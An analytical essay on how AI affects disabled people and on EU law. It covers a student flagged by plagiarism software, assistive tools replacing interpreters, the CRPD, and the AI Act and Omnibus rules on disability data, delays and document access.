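People can get into trouble for using a tool that meets all of Noori's conditions. Noori describes a student at a US university that supported the use of Grammarly, a writing assistant that also helps people with dyslexia. After Grammarly added an AI language model, the university's plagiarism software flagged the student's work as AI-generated. Noori writes that the university suspended the student, but the guide cites a news story with "probation", a lighter penalty, in its headline.

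Noori doesn't say that the student had a disability. Anyone who uses such a tool faces the same risk, although someone with dyslexia may find it harder to do without. A more accessible or cheaper Grammarly would not have prevented the mistake, which came from the university's detection software and the university's response to the result. Noori's remedies therefore focus on institutions: clear guidelines on the use of AI, and a legal right for students to appeal.

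Employers can create the same conflict. In the American survey, a blind jobseeker reported that an online English test gave stern warnings against having other applications open. The jobseeker therefore closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons.

### Replacing human help

Noori and Uldry worry that when a sign language glove wins a prize, politicians may conclude that it can replace interpreters. A weak tool could then leave deaf people worse off, because it would give a public body an excuse to stop paying for a service that works. Noori and Uldry don't cite a case in which this has happened. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Policy on the use of AI* allows its staff to use AI to assist human expertise but "never to replace it".

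Noori also gives a reason to use imperfect tools. *Building Inclusive AI at FOSDEM* (Noori, 2026) describes a conference of open-source programmers in Brussels where a deaf participant complained to a speaker that there were no captions and no interpreter. By the next day, the speaker had set up automatic transcription in a plain text window. Noori wrote that it "was not perfect, but it was better than having no access at all".

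This seems to conflict with Noori's 2023 statement to the OECD that developers should meet a higher standard before releasing an AI product, but Noori was thinking especially of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job. Someone who misses a few sentences of a talk loses little and can usually see that the transcript is garbled. A patient who gets a wrong but believable answer about medicine may be worse off than one who gets no answer and rings a nurse.

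Some disabled people would also rather use AI than ask a person for help. In the American survey, 60% of image description users preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive documents, provided the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users still preferred it. Privacy is therefore one of the conditions for assistive AI to help, and Noori's slides list privacy violations as a risk.

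The value of assistive AI depends on whether the person can still get human help. The transcription in Brussels did not replace an interpreter, because the organisers had not provided one. If they treat the transcription as a reason not to book an interpreter next year, deaf participants will be able to read the talks, but those who sign will still be unable to ask the speaker a question in their own language.

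## AI governance as a duty under the disability convention

Noori's legal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU is a party to the CRPD, so the convention binds it wherever it has the power to make law.
2. The convention requires governments to consult disabled people, protect them from discrimination and make technology accessible.
3. The AI Act is a product safety law that treats discrimination like a defect and makes accessibility compulsory only for high-risk AI.
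4. The Act therefore falls short of what the EU owes disabled people.

Noori's 2025 guide begins with the EU's obligations, citing recital 80 of the AI Act, and ends with a chapter on the Act's shortcomings. Noori doesn't describe AI governance as a duty under the convention in these terms. Most of the detail on what the convention requires comes from the treaty, UN bodies and legal scholars.

### What the convention requires

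Article 4(3) requires governments to closely consult disabled people and actively involve them, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. The UN committee that monitors the convention said in its General Comment No. 7 (2018) that this includes measures that affect disabled people's rights only indirectly, which would cover a law on hiring software. Noori tells disability organisations that they have "a right to participate in the development and governance of AI". The source is a report by Gerard Quinn, then the UN special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, who urged governments to support such organisations in monitoring AI.

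Article 5 requires governments to prohibit all discrimination based on disability and to make sure people get reasonable accommodation. Article 9 requires them to take appropriate measures to give disabled people equal access to information technology and to services open to the public. They must also promote accessible design at an early stage, when it costs least. Article 9 makes no exception for low-risk technology, so it covers an image describer sold to the public as well as software that decides on benefits. But the term "appropriate measures" leaves governments a lot of choice about how to provide equal access.

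Krupiy and Scheinin (2023), in *Disability discrimination in the digital realm*, argue that the convention can be interpreted as giving disabled people a wide range of rights when organisations use AI to make decisions. They add that using AI can "construct a disability". For example, a student's tics might never have mattered in an exam until software began to treat them as signs of cheating. They also propose a test for digital disability discrimination and show how lawyers could read it into the convention, though courts would still have to accept that reading.

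### Product safety and rights

The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, which Noori prepared, compares bias under the AI Act to a fault in a light bulb. Market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the rules and have mainly technical expertise, are responsible for finding such faults. But a light bulb that gives electric shocks is dangerous to everyone, while a hiring system can work well for most applicants and still shut out blind ones, so an inspector who looked only at its overall accuracy might pass it.

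In the 2025 slides, Noori argues that the Act's risk categories are designed mainly for the majority. A tool that reads medicine labels aloud is a minor convenience for most sighted people, but a blind person may have no other way to check the dose.

The guide's closing chapter also criticises the Act for not fully addressing cumulative harm, where many small disadvantages add up. Suppose a job application has four automated stages, and 90% of non-disabled applicants but only 80% of equally qualified disabled applicants pass each one. About 66% of the non-disabled applicants will get through all four, compared with 41% of the disabled applicants. If a different company makes the software for each stage, each company will see a gap of only ten percentage points. Noori makes a similar point about people who face several kinds of discrimination, such as disabled women from ethnic minorities.

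According to Noori, EDF's "digital rights allies" make the broader claim that lawmakers should have based the Act on rights instead of risks, and Noori cites the campaign group Access Now. One of Noori's examples supports this claim. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the guide says the reason is the unequal power between employers and employees and between schools and students. Yet the Act permits it in policing and migration, where the imbalance is usually greater, so a deaf asylum seeker has less protection than a deaf office worker against software that mistakes signing for anger.

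Still, the AI Act contains more rights than the label "product safety law" suggests. Developers of high-risk AI will have to look for bias that could harm fundamental rights, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

Noori's slides are inexact about two of these protections. Noori describes a fundamental rights impact assessment as necessary before anyone introduces high-risk AI, but Article 27 mostly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do one. Noori also criticises the Act because human rights organisations cannot file complaints for individuals. But under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, so a disability organisation can complain in its own name.

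Noori's conclusion is milder than the fourth step above. The slides call the Act "a positive initial step", and the closing chapter urges disability organisations to make the most of it. The chapter does not claim that the Act breaches the convention.

### Other laws and the EU's top court

Noori would have to look beyond the AI Act to show a breach of the convention, which doesn't require the EU to put every protection into one law. EU law already bans disability discrimination in employment, whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. Outside employment, disabled people depend much more on national law.

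Noori acknowledges that EU accessibility laws also apply to some AI that is not high-risk. The European Accessibility Act covers online shops, so it can apply to a shop's chatbot. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides another safeguard by generally forbidding organisations to make important decisions about people by computer alone. But a second reform package, the Data Omnibus, would loosen this rule. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, opposed the change in a joint statement. They warned that it could make automated rejection normal in areas such as employment, housing and credit. The statement is attached to *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission by the Dutch human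 rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. EDF's briefing cites Laura Caroli, one of the people behind the AI Act, who thinks the Data Omnibus may be the more serious threat to fundamental rights.

These laws weaken the claim that the EU has left disabled people unprotected, but they do not make the AI Act redundant. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination often doesn't know how the software reached its result. The records the AI Act requires could help the applicant prove a case under equality law.

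The convention is also hard to enforce directly. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU equality law must be interpreted consistently with the convention as far as possible. It used the convention's account of disability to decide when long-term illness could count as a disability. But in *Z. v A Government department* (2014), a case about leave for a woman who had a child through surrogacy, the court held that the convention lacks direct effect. Its provisions depend on further laws and are not precise and unconditional enough for anyone to challenge an EU directive's validity under them.

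A disabled person cannot expect an EU court to strike down the AI Act's limits on accessibility simply because they conflict with Article 9 of the convention. They could ask a court to interpret an unclear provision of the Act in line with the convention, and recital 80 would help. Noori's argument is therefore more useful for persuading lawmakers than for winning a lawsuit.

### Using disability data without consent

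The Omnibus raises a harder problem because two of the convention's aims, equality and privacy, can conflict. Under the GDPR, information about a person's disability usually counts as health data, which organisations can use only with a special justification, such as explicit consent. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk AI use such data without consent to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as employers and public authorities.

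EDF warns in its briefing that, without strict limits, this risks "turning inclusion into extraction". Data for sign language AI can include a person's face, movements and signing style, and speech recognition data can include the voices of people with atypical speech. EDF objects that disabled people could provide this data and carry the risks while companies own the systems and keep the profits. It argues that nobody should treat people's bodies and voices as "free raw material".

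The briefing predates the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the new Article 4a, an organisation may use sensitive data to address bias only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the data, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data. For the organisations that the Omnibus newly covers, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

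These limits are tighter than EDF's description suggests. The briefing mentions the preference for synthetic data and the bans on reuse and sharing, but leaves out the duties to delete the data and record the reasons. According to Cooley, a law firm, Parliament and the Council restored the requirement of strict necessity after the Commission proposed a broader permission. EDF is right, though, that organisations will often decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, because Article 4a does not require them to get approval first.

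How far Article 4a permits "extraction" depends on what counts as correcting bias. A company could hardly claim to be only correcting bias if it wanted to build a new sign language translator. It would have a better case if its speech recognition failed for people with atypical speech, since retraining the software on their voices could fix the problem. The company would have to delete the recordings afterwards, but it could keep the improved product. EDF's objection about fair payment would then hold even if the company obeyed every condition.

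The law also allows the newly covered organisations to test for bias but does not require it. Article 4a already applies, while the duty to check high-risk systems for bias starts in December 2027 at the earliest. According to the regulation, this gives developers time to prepare. Until then, a developer may use disability data without consent but has no duty under the AI Act to find out whether its system discriminates.

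EDF cites Equinet and ENNHRI in support of its objection, but reports only part of their view. The two networks did warn that the change could normalise the collection of sensitive data, but they also wrote that they "generally endorse" the wider permission, provided that strict necessity and the existing safeguards remained. They criticised the Commission's draft for requiring safeguards only "as appropriate", and the final text requires organisations to meet all the conditions. But lawmakers did not follow the networks' suggestion to tie the permission to concrete anti-discrimination duties. They also did not exclude children's data, despite a request from more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts.

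The EU's data protection authorities were also cautious about the wider permission. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* describes it as one of their central concerns. According to Mondaq, they recommended limiting it to cases where using the data is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is serious enough. The final law comes close to this.

### Why testers need disability data

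To find out whether a hiring system rejects blind applicants more often than others, somebody has to know which applicants are blind. Even then, there may be too few blind applicants to tell. Suppose 50 of an employer's 10,000 applicants are blind and the system shortlists 20% of all applicants. A fair system would shortlist about ten blind applicants, but by chance the number could easily be from five to fifteen. If the system shortlisted six, the employer couldn't tell whether it was biased.

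Employers could get a clearer answer by pooling their records, but Article 4a prevents them from sharing the sensitive data they process under it with one another. They could still share anonymous totals. The permission may therefore help less with small groups of disabled people than its supporters hope, and broad categories such as "disabled" can hide large differences between those groups.

Some tests don't need real people's data. Phutane and colleagues, for example, used invented job candidates to look for bias in language models. If an employer can find the bias that way, Article 4a does not let it use real applicants' health data. But invented candidates can't be used to test whether software recognises the speech of a person with cerebral palsy. Testers could generate an artificial voice, but EDF warns that synthetic data may reproduce the gaps and errors in the original data.

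Assistive tools may also need to know about a disability to adapt to it. A voice assistant that recognises a stutter could wait longer before treating a pause as the end of a command. *The Accessibility Paradox* (2026), a webinar notice from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, describes a conflict between accessibility law, which often requires systems to adapt to disabled users, and the AI Act's limits on inferring sensitive traits. The conflict is smaller than the notice suggests, because the Act's ban on biometric categorisation doesn't list disability.

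The convention supports collecting disability data. Article 31 requires governments to collect statistics and research data, break them down where appropriate, and use them to identify the barriers that disabled people face. In doing so, governments must comply with data protection law, protect confidentiality and privacy, and follow ethical principles. Noori could fairly reply that Article 31 is about government policy and gives private companies no right to use people's health data. But the article counts against any general claim that collecting disability data without individual consent conflicts with the convention.

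EDF's briefing only outlines an alternative. It calls for stronger duties on organisations that develop and use AI, and for disabled people to have meaningful choice, consent, control and fair compensation. It does not explain who would set the compensation or what would happen to a trained model if someone withdrew consent.

Paying volunteers for data is realistic for speech and sign language. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois has paid people with atypical speech to record their voices for research on speech recognition. Collecting data is harder in hiring, because applicants may feel they cannot refuse an employer's request, so their consent may not be free. Those who refuse may also differ from those who agree. An independent body could run the tests with paid volunteers, but it might miss problems that occur only with an employer's real applicants.

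### Delays and access to documents

EDF also criticises the Omnibus for delaying the high-risk rules. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. Cooley adds that companies were unsure how to prove that they complied. Equinet and ENNHRI replied that the Act's duties don't depend on voluntary standards, and that the Commission could have issued its own specifications.

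The duty to make high-risk AI accessible is postponed along with the other duties. The case for delay is weakest here, because developers can already use EN 301 549, a European accessibility standard named in Noori's guide.

The Omnibus delay also gives companies 16 more months to qualify for an exemption, an effect that EDF's briefing does not mention. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption with an earlier cutoff. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after December without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those that assess benefit claims, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

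EDF's other main complaint is about Article 77. Under the original Act, equality bodies could directly ask developers and users of high-risk AI for documents. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents where necessary and pass them on "without undue delay". EDF fears that an overworked authority could hold up or filter the requests. Equinet and ENNHRI add that the change could conflict with the EU directive that guarantees equality bodies effective access to information.

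The official reason for the change is to improve cooperation between authorities. EDF acknowledges that the regulation preserves any power equality bodies have under other laws to request documents directly. The change will therefore do most harm where those other powers are weak. The phrase "without undue delay" also sets no deadline that an equality body could enforce.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) never cites the CRPD in its briefing, even though Article 4(3) gives it a strong objection to the way the Omnibus was made. Equinet and ENNHRI criticised the Commission for proceeding without adequate public consultation or impact assessments. The regulation refers to consultations with stakeholders, but that does not show that the EU closely consulted disability organisations. In a summary of the briefing, *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, EDF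 supported a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but objected even there to the process and wanted more time for consultation and careful drafting.

### Canada's accessibility standard

The Canadian standard on accessible and equitable AI, from the committee Noori sits on, is closer to what the convention requires. It covers disabled people both when they use AI and when AI makes decisions about them. Organisations that follow it involve disabled people throughout a system's life, including in the decision whether to use AI. They also provide ways to consent and offer an equivalent alternative to people the system does not serve well.

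These requirements would address several of Noori's complaints about the AI Act. Systems would have to be accessible whether or not they are high-risk, and applicants whom the software cannot assess properly would have another way to apply. But the standard is voluntary unless the Canadian government makes it binding through regulations. The AI Act's rules are narrower, but a European employer that breaks them will eventually risk a fine.
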